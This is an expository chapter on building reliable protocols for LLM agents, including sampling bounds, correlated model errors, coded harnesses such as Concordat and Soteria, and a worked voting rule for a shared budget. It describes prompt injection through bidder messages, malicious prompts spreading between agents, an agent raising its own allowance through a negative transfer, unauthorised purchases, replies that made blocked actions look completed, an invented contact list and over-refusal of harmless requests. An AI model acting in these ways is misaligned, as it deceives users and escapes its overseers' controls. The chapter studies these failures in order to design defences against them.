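A programmer can sometimes prove that a program is correct for every possible input. Suppose a pricing program keeps two numbers, *first* and *second*, which both start at zero. If a new bid is higher than *first*, the program moves the old value of *first* into *second* and stores the bid in *first*. Otherwise, if the bid is higher than *second*, the program stores it in *second*.

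The proof uses the invariant that, after any number of bids, *first* and *second* hold the two highest so far, counting tied bids separately. This is true at the start, if zero stands for "no bid". Suppose it is true at some point and another bid arrives. A bid above *first* becomes the highest and pushes the old highest into second place. A bid above *second* but not above *first* becomes the second-highest. Any other bid changes nothing. The invariant therefore holds for any number of bids. With bids of $65, $90 and $90, the program ends with 90 in both variables and correctly charges $90, whereas an auctioneer model might misread the tie.

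The proof assumes that the compiler and the hardware work, that the bids arrive as positive numbers, and that "second-highest, counting ties" is the rule the designer wanted.

No current method can prove from a language model's billions of parameters that it will price every auction correctly, so a designer can only run it many times and count the failures. If it completes n independent runs without failing, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate is about 3/n. This bound is the failure rate p at which the probability of n runs without a failure, (1 − p)ⁿ, is 5%. Taking logarithms gives n ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) ≈ −p, so p ≈ 3/n.

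A claim of fewer than 1 failure in 1,000 therefore needs about 3,000 clean runs. A single failure raises the requirement considerably.

| Failures in n runs | 95% upper bound | Runs needed to claim under 1 in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0/n | About 3,000 |
| 1 | 4.7/n | About 4,700 |
| 2 | 6.3/n | About 6,300 |

The bound applies only to the kinds of situation the designer sampled. In Sikaroudi's tests, the agent never broke the rule in 50 tasks with cooperative customers, which gives an upper bound of about 6%, but the same agent broke it in 23% of runs with impatient customers. Running one scenario 3,000 times doesn't bound the failure rate in other scenarios. Random sampling is also a poor guide to what a dishonest bidder can achieve, because that bidder will search for a message that works.

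Sampling has the same limits when a programmer tests code without proving it correct. Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, had AI agents write a program from a specification for a missile-launch decision. Of 69 attempts, 48 produced a program that passed 200 random tests. By the 3/n rule, such a program could still fail on up to 1.5% of inputs. When the researchers ran all 48 on a million inputs, 27 never failed, but the worst failed 10,469 times, or about 1% of the time. A program with that failure rate has roughly a 12% chance of passing 200 random tests.

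Most of the faulty programs made the same mistake. To test whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size, they calculated the circle that passes through all three, which is sometimes larger than the smallest circle that contains them. Correcting this calculation fixes the result for every input it affects, including untested ones, but editing a prompt does not guarantee this.

### Shared errors and fault thresholds

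Designers often add participants to compensate for unreliable ones. Under the one-third limit described earlier, a group of ten can tolerate three participants that behave arbitrarily. If faulty participants can only crash, *The Six Sigma Agent* (2026) puts the limit at just under half, so the same group can tolerate four.

Suppose ten agents each fail 5% of the time. If their failures are independent, four or more fail together about once in 1,000 runs. If they are identical copies that always fail on the same cases, all ten fail together in 5% of runs, which is about fifty times as often.

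This does not contradict the theorems, which do not require failures to be independent. He and Yu (2026), in *The Honest Quorum Problem*, point out that the faulty participants may even collude. The theorems do require that the number of faulty participants stay within the limit and that all the others apply the rules correctly. Correlated errors make it hard to justify any assumption about how many will fail together. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) argues that the classical guarantees do not apply to language models at all, because those guarantees assume deterministic and verifiable behaviour. That is too strong, since some agreement protocols use random choices themselves.

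Copies of one model have the same training and usually the same prompt. If the prompt contains an ambiguous pricing rule, ten copies checking the same sale may all approve the same wrong price. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2025), in *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, call this kind of failure monoculture collapse.

Different models can also fail together if they rely on the same information. In *The Illusion of Independent Quorums*, He and Yu (2026) consider five reviewers, any three of whom can approve a change to a computer system. If three read the same outdated measurement, that one fault can get a harmful change approved. Adding ten more reviewers does not help if the threshold stays at three, because the same three can still approve the change. This is a theoretical result, but the reasoning applies to any group with a fixed approval threshold.

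Several recent studies have measured how often errors coincide. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compares models' wrong answers on two public leaderboards of multiple-choice tests. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) measures how much majority voting improved reliability when twelve models wrote programs for 224 problems. The table compares these results, and those of Ron and colleagues, with what independent errors would produce.

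| Study and measure | Observed | If errors were independent |
|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues: two models that are both wrong choose the same answer, 71 models | 60% | 33% |
| Kim and colleagues: the same measure, 349 models | 42% | 13% |
| Ron and colleagues: inputs on which at least two of 48 programs fail | 429 | 115 |
| Nogueira and colleagues: share of the possible gain from voting, five programs by one model | 24% | 100% |
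| Nogueira and colleagues: the same measure, programs by different models | 44% | 100% |

Kim and colleagues found that more accurate models had more similar errors, even when they came from different companies, so the problem may not disappear as models improve. In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, Tieman and Markou (2026) also found that models shared more errors than expected by chance. They tested 38 models on ten benchmarks and scored shared errors on a scale where 0 is chance level and 1 is the maximum. Pairs of models with the most similar writing patterns averaged 0.167, and the least similar pairs still averaged 0.086.

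Giving copies of a model different instructions may not do much to make them fail on different tests. Nogueira and colleagues tried a plain prompt, one that asked for step-by-step reasoning, and one that asked for an unconventional solution. The choice of prompt made almost no difference to which tests the programs failed. Failures also coincided more on unusual inputs, such as values at the edge of the permitted range, where a designer would most want an independent check.

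Combining different models does not always beat using one good model. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models answered 84.3% of questions correctly, while the best single model answered 90.5% correctly. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but the vote did not always select the right answer. Shared errors can also look convincing. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) found that GPT-4.1 and Claude models gave some of the same wrong answers with high confidence, though its sample was too small to show how often this happens.

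Voting can still be worthwhile. In Ron and colleagues' experiment, single programs failed on an average of 387 inputs per million, while majority votes of three programs failed on 131. The experiment repeated a 1986 study in which human-written programs also failed together more often than chance would predict, so correlated errors are not unique to AI.

*Rethinking the Reliability of Multi-agent System* (2025) reports that groups of models solving school mathematics problems withstood up to six malicious agents out of seven. The classical limit concerns what a protocol can guarantee against any possible behaviour, and the study tested only some attacks, so this result does not show that groups of models can exceed the limit. An honest agent can also check a mathematical answer for itself. In Berdoz and colleagues' consensus task, by contrast, no number was more correct than another, and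 a single adversary caused most groups to fail.

### Instructions inside messages

In the coded auction, the form accepts only one number, so a bidder cannot use it to send anything else. An auctioneer model reads the designer's rules and the bidders' messages as one body of text. If a bidder writes that the seller has cancelled the secrecy rule, the model may treat this as an instruction and disclose the other bids. Security researchers call this prompt injection. It lets one participant change the rules another follows, even if every message arrives in the right order and format.

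Programs can have a similar weakness. Attackers have long typed database commands into web forms, and badly written websites have executed them. Programmers can prevent this by sending the command and the user's text to the database separately, so the database never executes the text. A harness can label a bidder's message as untrusted, but the label is only more text for the model to interpret.

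An attack can also spread. El Mir and colleagues cite work by Lee and Tiwari in which one compromised agent passed malicious prompts to others. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* notes that the share of compromised agents can therefore grow while a system runs. A group of ten agents that tolerates up to three faulty ones may start with one and later exceed that limit because the agents read one another's messages.

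### Agents that lose their role

An agent can also stop playing its role when nobody is attacking it. *Echoing* (Shekkizhar, Cosentino and colleagues, 2025) studied conversations between agents, mostly buyers and sellers of hotel rooms, cars and supplies. Sometimes an agent began to mirror its partner, which the researchers call echoing. In one example, a customer agent started to talk like the hotel and proposed a package, which the hotel agent accepted.

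Across more than 2,500 conversations, echoing rates ranged from 5% to 70%, depending on the model and setting. The average was 32.8% for reasoning models and 37.7% for the others, and more reasoning effort made no difference. Explicit instructions to represent only the customer reduced echoing but did not eliminate it. Requiring structured replies reduced it to 9%. The lowest rates are uncertain because the conversations were classified by a GPT-4o judge that agreed with human reviewers only 91.1% of the time.

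Echoing typically began after seven or more turns, so a short test could miss it. About 93% of the conversations ended in a completed deal, so a score based on completion would have missed the problem too. In a program, the buyer's role is a stored value that the seller's messages can change only if the code allows it.

### Changes after a model update

A program behaves the same way until somebody changes its code or something it depends on, such as a library. A protocol prompt depends on the model in the same way, but the company that supplies the model may replace it without any change to the prompt. Few tests directly compare how a protocol prompt performs before and after the model is replaced, so the best evidence comes from running the same prompt on different models.

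Updating a model can improve or worsen conformance. Llama 4 Scout bid truthfully in auctions where Llama 3.1 8B rarely did, but GPT-5 complied less well than the older GPT-4o under orders from a senior figure. An update can also change how a model interprets a particular sentence. For example, the "price to win" wording misled Claude Sonnet 5 but not the GPT-5 models.

After a model update, 3,000 clean runs with the old model no longer support a bound of 1 in 1,000 on the failure rate. The designer has to repeat the tests or keep using the old model for as long as the supplier offers it. Programmers also rerun their tests after updating a library, but a proof about code that the update did not touch remains valid.

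### The DAO: a program that ran as written

Code can fail badly even when it runs exactly as written. The DAO was an investment fund that operated as a program on the Ethereum blockchain. In spring 2016 it raised about $150 million in ether, Ethereum's currency. Its terms gave the code precedence over any description in ordinary language. On June 17, an attacker took about 3.6 million ether, then worth more than $50 million, by using the function that let investors leave the fund.

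In simplified form, the code looked up a member's balance, sent the money and then set the balance to zero. On Ethereum, the recipient can itself be a program that runs when money arrives. The attacker's program responded to each payment by requesting another before the fund had reset the balance. Because the balance had not changed, the code paid again. With a balance of 100, ten requests would yield 1,000.

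Resetting the balance before sending the money would have stopped the attack. A formal proof might also have exposed the error, but only if somebody had stated the right property to prove. The code satisfied the rule that each payment must equal the recorded balance, but it violated the rule that no member may receive more than their share in total.

A model instructed to pay each departing member once might have refused the second request. Reading a rule for its intent helps when the purpose is clear and the programmers overlooked a possibility, as they did here. But the model would have needed a record of payments still in progress, because the recorded balance did not show them.

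Giving a model this discretion would also have created new risks. An attacker could have told it that the earlier payments had failed. The computers that run Ethereum must all reach the same result from the same transaction, and separately sampled model judgements cannot guarantee that. People also disagreed about what the fund's rules meant. In an open letter, someone claiming to be the attacker argued that the code permitted the withdrawals. In July 2016, most of the network adopted a change that returned the money, while a minority rejected it and continued the original blockchain as Ethereum Classic.

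Using a model to interpret intent would probably have been most useful before the launch, when it could have compared the code with the plain-language description and looked for ways to withdraw more than one's share. A false alarm then would have taken up some of a programmer's time, while a wrong refusal during operation could have kept a member from their money.

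## Dividing a protocol between prose and code

A designer can put part of a protocol in a prompt and part in code. In several recent designs, code stores the protocol's current state and works out which steps are legal, and the model chooses among them. In the auction, for example, code would track which bidders had already bid. A bidder model could choose any amount, but it could not bid twice or close the sale.

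*Code as Agent Harness* (Fu, Wei and colleagues, 2026) gives three reasons to use code for such work: a machine can execute it, people and programs can inspect it, and it keeps its state between steps. The paper adds that human intent is not itself code, although code can represent parts of it.

Code can remove an illegal step from the model's options, or reject the step once the model proposes it, as Albayaydh and Zhao's checks on bargaining messages did. It can also leave the step available and penalize it afterwards, as the fines in the Cournot market did.

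### Concordat, step by step

Concordat (October 2026), Sikaroudi's library, relies mainly on withholding. A developer writes the agent as a Python class whose methods are the agent's tools. A label on each method gives the state in which the tool is legal and the states it can lead to. The library builds the state machine from these labels and then runs each turn as follows:

1. It looks up the current state and sends the model only the tools that are legal there. In the refund agent's start state, that is the identity check alone.
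2. If the model calls a different tool anyway, or uses invalid arguments, the library returns an error. The tool's code never runs, so the call has no side effects.
3. If the call is legal, the tool runs, and its result determines the next state.
4. The library adds the list of actions that are now legal to the tool's result, and the next turn begins.

The model can make only one call at a time, because the first call may change which tools are legal for the second.

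Some steps, such as approving a refund, belong to people. The library passes the agent's request to an approver function supplied by the application, which returns "approve" or "reject". Concordat cannot check that a person is behind the function, so a careless developer could supply one that always approves.

The library also limits how many tokens and tool calls an agent may use. When one agent hands work to another, the second agent's allowance comes out of the first one's. An early version accepted negative allowances, so an agent could increase its own by giving another agent a negative one. As with the DAO, the code enforced a faulty rule exactly as written. Sikaroudi corrected the rule in the next version.

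Developers can extend an agent, but not in ways that bypass its protocol. If someone adds an "instant refund" tool that skips the identity check and the approval, the library rejects the new agent before it runs.

Even this design relies partly on the prompt. In the first live run, a model treated an earlier result as unreliable because the tool that had produced it was no longer on the list. Sikaroudi then explained in the system prompt that tools appear step by step.

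### The airline experiment

Sikaroudi tested the library on the airline tasks of τ-bench, a benchmark of simulated customer service. The protocol had two working states, *chatting* and *confirmed*. The agent could look things up in both states but change a booking only in *confirmed*. A customer message containing "yes", "yep" or "yeah" switched the state to *confirmed*, and any other message switched it back to *chatting*. The prompt-only agent had the same airline policy and could use every tool at any time.

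The table shows the results with customers who pushed back the first time the agent asked for confirmation.

| Result | Claude Haiku 5.5, prompt-only | Claude Haiku 5.5, Concordat | gpt-4.1, prompt-only | gpt-4.1, Concordat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task-runs | 128 | 128 | 50 | 50 |
| Task-runs with an unconfirmed change | 29 | 0 | 13 | 0 |
| Unconfirmed changes in total | 50 | 0 | 26 | 0 |
| Task-runs passed | 112 | 105 | 20 | 22 |

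The Concordat agent was bound to score zero violations, because the same test for a "yes" both unlocked the tools and counted the violations. The informative figures are the prompt-only agent's violations and the number of tasks each agent passed. Sikaroudi read the customer messages before 49 of the violations and found that 47 were pushback or did not confirm anything. In the other two, the customer had said "go ahead", which arguably counts as consent.

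The test would also accept "yes, but not that one". The two-state protocol doesn't compare the change the agent makes with the one the customer confirmed, so that part of the rule still depends on the prompt. Sikaroudi recommends a structured confirmation, such as a button, for real use.

The benchmark's own score, which checks only the final database and what the agent told the customer, missed most of the violations. It did catch one of gpt-4.1's worst errors. A customer who wanted to downgrade a family's flights refused to confirm, and the prompt-only agent then created a booking nobody asked for. The Concordat agent asked again, got a yes and made the correct change.

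Neither difference in task success was statistically significant, though the Haiku data are also consistent with a true drop of around 10 percentage points. The main cause of the Haiku gap was that the Concordat agent tended to hand reluctant customers over to a human. Sikaroudi therefore added three sentences to its prompt, saying that pushback is neither a confirmation nor a reason to transfer. In the later gpt-4.1 runs, the Concordat agent transferred fewer customers than the prompt-only agent (7 versus 11). Because the model and the prompt changed at the same time, it is unclear how much the added sentences helped.

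In the first Haiku run under pressure, the Concordat agent tried only once to change a booking without confirmation. Withholding the tools had prevented nearly all the violations, leaving almost nothing to reject.

### Choosing from a list of legal messages

Joshi and colleagues' Ahoy (June 2026) applies a similar division to exchanges between several parties. Each type of message specifies what its sender must already know and what new information the message creates. For example, a buyer must know the item and the price to accept a quote. Accepting or rejecting the quote creates a response, and each purchase can have only one response, so the buyer cannot do both.

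The adapter, which is ordinary code, compares these requirements with the information the agent has and lists the legal messages. In one example, a seller had quoted $4 for a pen. The adapter gave the buyer model four numbered options: request another quote, report the purchase as completed, reject the quote, or accept it. The model returns a number and fills in any new details, such as the delivery address. The adapter checks the message again before sending it.

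The second option shows why a legal message can still be a mistake. "Completed" requires only the purchase number, the item and the price, which the buyer has as soon as it receives a quote. A buyer model could therefore send "Completed" to express satisfaction with a pen it had never ordered, and Ahoy would treat the buyer's role as finished. Another of the published protocols, read literally, allows a customer to request both standard and express delivery. Once both requests arrive, the merchant can confirm neither, because each confirmation requires that the other request not exist. In the published runs, the model avoided both mistakes.

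Joshi and colleagues report seven runs with about 50 model calls, all on Claude Haiku 4.5. The agents sent no illegal or malformed messages, and the adapter never had to reject one. But the model always chose from a list of legal messages, so these runs don't show whether it would conform without the list. Testing that would require giving the model only the written protocol and having it work out the legal messages itself. Even with the list, a model with a failure rate of about 6% could still produce 50 clean calls. Joshi and colleagues leave comparisons with other designs and tests on other models to future work.

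When a protocol involves several agents, their steps also have to fit together. In *Provable Coordination for LLM Agents via Message Sequence Charts* (Bollig, Függer and Nowak, 2026), the designer writes one description of the whole exchange, and software derives a separate program for each agent from it. Suppose agent A keeps tossing a coin until it gets tails, and agent B has to take one step for every heads. B cannot see the coin, so the software adds a message that tells B whether to continue. A designer who writes a separate prompt for each agent could easily forget that message.

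Bollig and colleagues proved that the resulting programs cannot deadlock and checked the proof by computer. The guarantee covers the exchange of messages but not what the models write in them. If a model calculates the price in such an auction, the price will reach the right bidder but may be wrong.

### What happens after a refusal

Other experiments show how much a coded check adds to rules that are already in the prompt. *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (Kamath, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) used rules such as identifying a customer before opening an order. The software checks each proposed tool call against the record of earlier calls and makes the model retry if the call breaks a rule. It also checks that the order belongs to the customer the agent has identified. With these checks, conformance rose from 77.4% to 100% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and from 83.7% to 100% for GPT-5.

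Task success also rose, from 71.8% to 75.2% and from 66.1% to 70.6%. Part of that gain may come from how success is defined, since a task counts as successful only if the agent also complied with the policy.

A check that stops the agent without helping it continue can do harm. In *AgentLTL*, Elkoussy and Perez (2026) tested seven models on procedures of 2 to 50 tool calls. In one condition, software blocked an illegal call and issued a warning, but let the call through if the model repeated it. Compliance improved for five of the seven models. In a harsher condition, the software ended a run after repeated violations, and three of the models scored lower than with no enforcement. They warn that stopping partway through a transaction can leave a system in an inconsistent state. For example, an auction might stop after charging the winner but before transferring the item.

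*Soteria* (He, Desai et al., 2026) reduces this risk by checking a plan before the agent starts. Suppose an airline allows cancellations only within 24 hours of booking and only if no flight has departed. If a model's plan checks the time but not the flights, a program verifier finds the omission and the model tries to repair the plan. If no version passes every check within a limited number of attempts, the agent starts with the best partly verified plan. A second check therefore runs before each call, in case the plan is still faulty or the agent deviates from it. If that check blocks a call, the agent can consult the plan's remaining steps to find another way forward.

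Across 207 tasks and four models, Soteria's agents conformed 100% of the time, while the other methods reached at most 93%. Soteria's agents also completed more tasks than the best alternative for every combination of model and benchmark. The 100% refers to conformance with a formal version of each policy, which a model drafted and the researchers compared with the original clause by clause. The software would not have enforced any rule they missed.

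*How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?* compares several levels of control over an agent on the same tasks. The agent had to carry out a ten-step project, follow the order of the steps, and repeat a finished step only when instructed to. The table shows how often Qwen3-235B completed a whole project without a mistake, with 128 runs per cell.

| What the agent has | Without reasoning before each turn | With reasoning |
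|---|---|---|
| Plan and transcript only | 38% | 80% |
| Accurate checklist as well | 55% | 80% |
| Instruction each turn on what to do | 84% | 88% |
| Instruction, plus code that blocks violations | 98% | 95% |

Without reasoning, the model sometimes repeated a step that the checklist marked as done. Reasoning removed most of the difference between the methods, and the last two methods no longer differed significantly. Stronger models may need less enforcement on tasks like these, but the requests came from a cooperative user and gave the agent no reason to break a rule.

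How software reports a refusal also matters. In tests with a smaller Qwen model, *How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?* found that the agent's replies to the user made 70 of 86 blocked actions look like completed work. This stopped when the software reported the refusal in the same turn.

### The case for prose

A written protocol is easier to read and change than a program, and a model can apply it to messages that no programmer anticipated. *Natural-Language Agent Harnesses* (March 2026) supports part of this argument. The researchers rewrote the control logic of three code harnesses as plain English documents, then tested each document both as an ordinary prompt and with a shared runtime that interpreted it. All versions used gpt-5.4-mini, and the table gives the share of tasks completed.

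| Benchmark | Original code | Document as a prompt | Document with the shared runtime |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software bugs) | 67.0% | 77.0% | 73.0% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 (command-line tasks) | 36.0% | 57.3% | 53.9% |
| OSWorld (using a desktop computer) | 47.1% | 47.9% | 46.3% |

The documents matched or beat the code on task outcomes, except on OSWorld, where they scored less than one point lower. They were also far shorter, with the bug-fixing harness shrinking from about 60,100 tokens of code and related material to 2,900 tokens of prose. A designer can add or remove one written rule and measure the effect. For example, instructions to keep the task's state in files raised the OSWorld score from 44.4% to 58.3%.

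Prose replaced only part of the code. The documents set out the stages of the work, the agents' roles, and when to check, retry or stop. The runtime combined fixed written instructions with a small program that called the model, ran its commands, enforced time limits and kept logs. Separate code ran tests, interpreted outputs and isolated the agent from the rest of the computer. On all three benchmarks, the documents did slightly better as ordinary prompts than with the runtime, but the ordinary prompts ran in Codex CLI, which is itself a coded harness. The researchers recommend that real systems keep safety, permissions and evaluation in code.

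The large gap on Terminal-Bench arose because the coded harness, developed for Claude Opus 4.6, required the model to call a "task complete" tool twice before it could stop. Instead of making the second call, gpt-5.4-mini often wrote "DONE", and the harness made it continue. Of 89 runs, 66 timed out, including 21 in which the agent had already solved the task. A person would have accepted "DONE" as a sign that the model had finished, but the code required the second call. This is a weakness of exact rules, although a fairer comparison would have adapted the code to the new model.

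The study measured conformance only in part, by comparing runs with those of the original code on two of the three benchmarks. With the shared runtime, the score for keeping steps in the same order was 0.78 for bug fixing and 0.54 for command-line tasks. A low score does not prove a violation, because the documents deliberately allowed agents to take other routes. The required output files were nearly always present, but the scores for passing information between agents were only 0.32 and 0.55. The researchers did not report how often an agent broke a rule in its document. Their results show that prose can organise work about as productively as code, but not that it can preserve a protocol's guarantees.

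The argument for prose is stronger when a rule depends on what a message means. In the ten-step projects, another model call had to match each user request to a step before the code could enforce anything. On reworded requests, the matching was still about 98% accurate, but the success rate with enforcement fell from 100% to 78%, because one wrong match can make a whole project fail. On PM-Bench, where the agent has to notice a cue in ordinary text, enforcement could lower the score. The smaller Qwen model scored 63% with only the transcript and 55% when code enforced the matcher's judgement.

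Models also seem to judge better from prose than from a more formal version of the same rule. *PolicyGuard* (2026), a system that checks coding agents for leaks of sensitive data, was 6.1 percentage points more accurate with a policy in ordinary language than with the same information in JSON, a structured data format.

But a clear written policy does not ensure that a model will follow it. *Preference Is Not Permission* (2026) tested whether sixteen models would buy something at once or ask the user first. Without a written policy, they made between 39% and 87% of the purchases that the user had not authorised. A short policy based on the user's own choices lowered this rate for every model, by 35 percentage points on average. It also raised the share of authorised purchases that they failed to make automatically, from 15% to 36%.

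In *AgentPolicyForge* (2026), a leading model with a policy in its prompt carried out forbidden actions in 13% to 15% of the episodes meant to provoke them and refused about 9% of harmless requests. Following the rules is also a separate ability from completing the work. In *CRM-Agent-Bench* (2026), which tests agents on business software, the model that avoided forbidden actions most often (95.2%) ranked 14th of 16 overall.

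### Which steps to give to code

Models follow some parts of a procedure much less reliably than others. In Elkoussy and Perez's tests without enforcement, the seven models passed 86% to 98% of the checks on how many times they called each tool, but only 11% to 69% of the checks on the overall order of the calls. Some of the ordering failures came from making several calls at once when the procedure required one at a time. These failures often did not make the answer wrong. DeepSeek-V4-Pro passed only 15% of the ordering checks but gave the correct answer 94% of the time. In a sealed-bid auction, however, making several calls at once could reveal a bid before bidding closes.

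The table combines these results with those from earlier sections. The evidence is strongest for ordering and weakest for unforeseen situations, where no study here directly compared prose and code versions of the same protocol.

| Step | Best assigned to | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Ordering | Code | Elkoussy and Perez found order to be every model's weakest point. Coded checks raised conformance to 100% in tests by Kamath and colleagues. |
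| Counting | Code | Models usually make the right number of calls, but a wrong tally can look plausible, and a few lines of code count exactly. |
| Secrecy | Code that keeps the secret out of other agents' contexts | Models without private memory passed at most 12% of Hangman games. Even with notes, Qwen3-32B tended to name its hidden illness in public replies. |
| Identity | Code, using logins or signatures | GPT-5.3-Codex often signed its work with another model's name. Code can compare a customer's identity with an order's owner, as in the system by Kamath and colleagues. |
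| Judging meaning | A model with a written policy, and code to limit the damage from mistakes | A keyword test accepts "yes, but not that one". *PolicyGuard* judged better from prose than from JSON, but written policies did not end unauthorised purchases in *Preference Is Not Permission*. |
| Handling the unforeseen | A model that proposes a response within coded limits, and a person who approves anything irreversible | A coded stopping rule kept gpt-5.4-mini working on tasks it had already solved. A checked plan gave agents a way to continue after a refusal in tests by He and colleagues. |

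## Writing safety rules for groups of agents in prose

A company whose agents all spend from one account might give them this rule: "Before any agent spends from the shared budget, a majority of the others must approve, voting without seeing each other's votes." Somebody has to decide exactly what this rule means before a designer can choose which parts to put in prose and which in code, even though most people would probably find it clear.

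### What the sentence leaves open

Suppose five agents share $1,000. When one of them wants to buy something, the other four vote, and three votes make a majority. The table lists some points that reasonable readers could still interpret differently.

| Open point | Possible readings | A case where they differ |
|---|---|---|
| Majority of whom | The original agents, or every agent now running | The requester has started six helper agents, which outnumber the other four voters |
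| Abstentions | An abstention counts against the purchase, or drops out of the count | Two approvals, one rejection and one abstention |
| Ties | The purchase fails, or the agents vote again | A 2–2 vote |
| Time limit | The vote stays open until all four have answered, or closes at a deadline | One agent has crashed |
| Splitting | One vote covers a whole order, or each payment needs its own | A $450 order in three payments of $150 |
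| Seeing a vote | Reading another agent's ballot, or learning its content in any way | An agent hears that "two of us have already said yes" |

Other gaps appear only when someone works through the procedure. For example, the sentence doesn't prevent an agent from asking again after a refusal. Suppose each of the four voters independently has a 30% chance of approving a doubtful purchase and decides afresh each time. The chance that at least three approve is 4 × 0.3³ × 0.7 + 0.3⁴, or about 8%. If the requester submits the same purchase ten times, the chance that it passes at least once is about 58%.

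Votes can also leak through the order of events. Suppose the harness polls four voters one at a time and stops as soon as the result is certain. Three approvals or two rejections settle the vote, so the harness polls the last voter only if the first three votes were two approvals and one rejection. Without seeing any ballots, the last voter can work this out and know that its own vote will decide the result.

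Read literally, the rule could stop all work. If the shared budget pays for the agents' model calls, casting a vote costs money, so each vote would first need another vote. The rule also doesn't limit total spending. Two agents might see the $1,000 balance and ask for $600 and $700, and the voters could approve both without breaking the rule.

When a rule has one of these gaps, different agents may act on different interpretations of it. A programmer faces the same gaps, but writing the program forces a single answer to each, though the programmer may not notice there was a choice.

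### The rule as states and invariants

The next table shows one way to settle these points for a single purchase request, from start to finish. The harness fixes the list of voters when voting opens, and a separate allowance pays for the agents' model calls.

| State | What happens | Next state |
|---|---|---|
| Submitted | The harness checks that the request names an item, a seller, a top price and a reason, then sets the money aside | Voting, or Refused if a field is empty or the money is not available |
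| Voting | Each of the other four agents votes once. After ten minutes, or once all four votes are in, the harness counts them | With three approvals, Approved if the price is under $200 and Under review if it is higher. Otherwise Refused |
| Under review | A named person has 24 hours to approve | Approved, or Refused if the person rejects it or does not answer |
| Approved | The harness has an hour to pay the seller | Paid, or Lapsed if the payment does not go through |

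Paid, Refused and Lapsed are final states. Because every other state has a deadline, each request ends within 25 hours and 10 minutes. Five invariants must hold throughout:

1. The money paid and the money set aside never exceed $1,000 in total.
2. The harness pays only for requests with three approvals from different listed voters, and from $200 upwards also a person's approval.
3. It pays for each request at most once, to the named seller, and no more than the top price.
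4. While a vote is open, no agent's input contains another agent's vote or a running count.
5. Each agent can submit at most one request per seller per day.

We can prove the first invariant as follows. Let P be the money paid and R the money set aside, both zero at the start. The harness accepts a request with maximum price c only if P + R + c is at most $1,000, and then adds c to R. With $600 already set aside, it therefore refuses the request for $700. When the harness pays a price q, which is at most c, it subtracts c from R and adds q to P, so the total doesn't rise. A refusal or a lapse lowers R. No other step changes either number, so the total stays within $1,000 whatever the models write.

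The proof assumes that the harness handles one step at a time and that no agent has another way to pay, such as a saved credit card. The fourth invariant is also weaker than the original sentence might suggest. The harness can buffer the ballots and close the agents' chat during a vote, but two agents may have discussed the purchase beforehand.

### What to give to prose, code and people

| Part of the rule | Best assigned to | Reason |
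|---|---|---|
| Whether a purchase is worthwhile | Prose, for the voters to apply | It depends on what the request means, and nobody can list every good purchase in advance |
| Who votes, what counts as a majority and how long a vote lasts | A person decides once, and code applies the decision | These choices distribute power and risk, so a model cannot look up the right answer |
| Hiding and counting the votes | Code | A model that handles the ballots could reveal or miscount them |
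| Setting money aside and paying | Code | The proof of the spending limit depends on these steps |
| Whether several requests are really one purchase | Prose for the definition, code to total the spending, a person for doubtful cases | Three $150 orders may be unrelated, or they may avoid the $200 review |
| Purchases of $200 or more | A person | The money may be hard to recover, and there should be few enough requests to read properly |

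The voters' prompt can then be short: "Approve the purchase if the project needs it this month and the price is fair. If you cannot tell, reject it and name what is missing."

### The Australian government's report

*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) lists several of the same measures. The Gradient Institute prepared the report for Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources, and it appeared on 10 August 2026. It offers a selection of controls for each type of failure but prescribes no fixed set, because the right controls depend on how likely a failure is and how much harm it would do. It makes no policy recommendations.

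One of its main concerns is that an agent, while working, may interpret an instruction differently from how the person meant it. The control it stresses most is the structured handoff, in which agents exchange records with fixed fields instead of free text. In its example, an assistant asks a booking agent in plain words for a trip to Sydney. The booking agent assumes the traveller is an executive at head office and buys a business-class ticket from the wrong airport. A form with empty fields for airport and cabin class would have made the booking agent stop and ask. The request form in the state machine works the same way.

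Fixed fields don't remove every ambiguity. Reid and colleagues describe a coffee order with the quantity 18 and the date 03-07-2026. The buyer means 18 bags on 7 March, but the supplier reads it as 18 crates on 3 July. Reid and colleagues therefore suggest that organisations agree on a shared vocabulary. For the budget rule, the designer would have to specify whether the top price includes tax and delivery.

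For group decisions, they suggest hiding the other agents' answers at first and varying the order in which agents contribute. They also suggest checking an agent's authority again at every important action. In another example, a manager authorises a purchasing agent to spend $20,000 and then corrects the limit to $10,000 during several days of negotiation. The agent checks its limit only at the start, so it closes a deal for more than $10,000. The state machine above has the same weakness if the company cuts the budget after a vote, so the harness should check the limit again just before it pays.

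The report also covers shared budgets. If a team of agents draws on one daily pool of API credits, each has a reason to use as much as its task needs, and together they may exhaust the pool and stall everyone's work. The suggested controls include quotas, prices and automatic slowdowns. Reid and colleagues argue that voluntary restraint fails when the agents belong to different organisations, because less restrained agents take what the others leave.

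Human approval has limits too. One suggestion is to cap how many decisions each reviewer makes and to insert requests known to be bad, to see whether reviewers catch them.

The airport, coffee, purchasing and credit examples are illustrations, so they show how a control would work but not how often it succeeds. The report also describes a real failure in AI Village, a public experiment with agents from several companies. OpenAI's o3 invented a list of 93 contacts, and another agent created an empty file with a matching name. Four agents then spent four days looking for the list, although people repeatedly told them it did not exist. Blind voting would not protect a budget from such a mistake, because every voter might rely on the same false file.

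### Different readings of one rule

The voters' prompt still contains words like "needs" and "fair", which models may apply differently. *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (He, Nadeem and colleagues, 2025) measured such differences using 56 rules adapted from the 2023 version of Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models. Five open-weight models with 27 to 70 billion parameters judged whether chatbot replies from real conversations complied with each rule.

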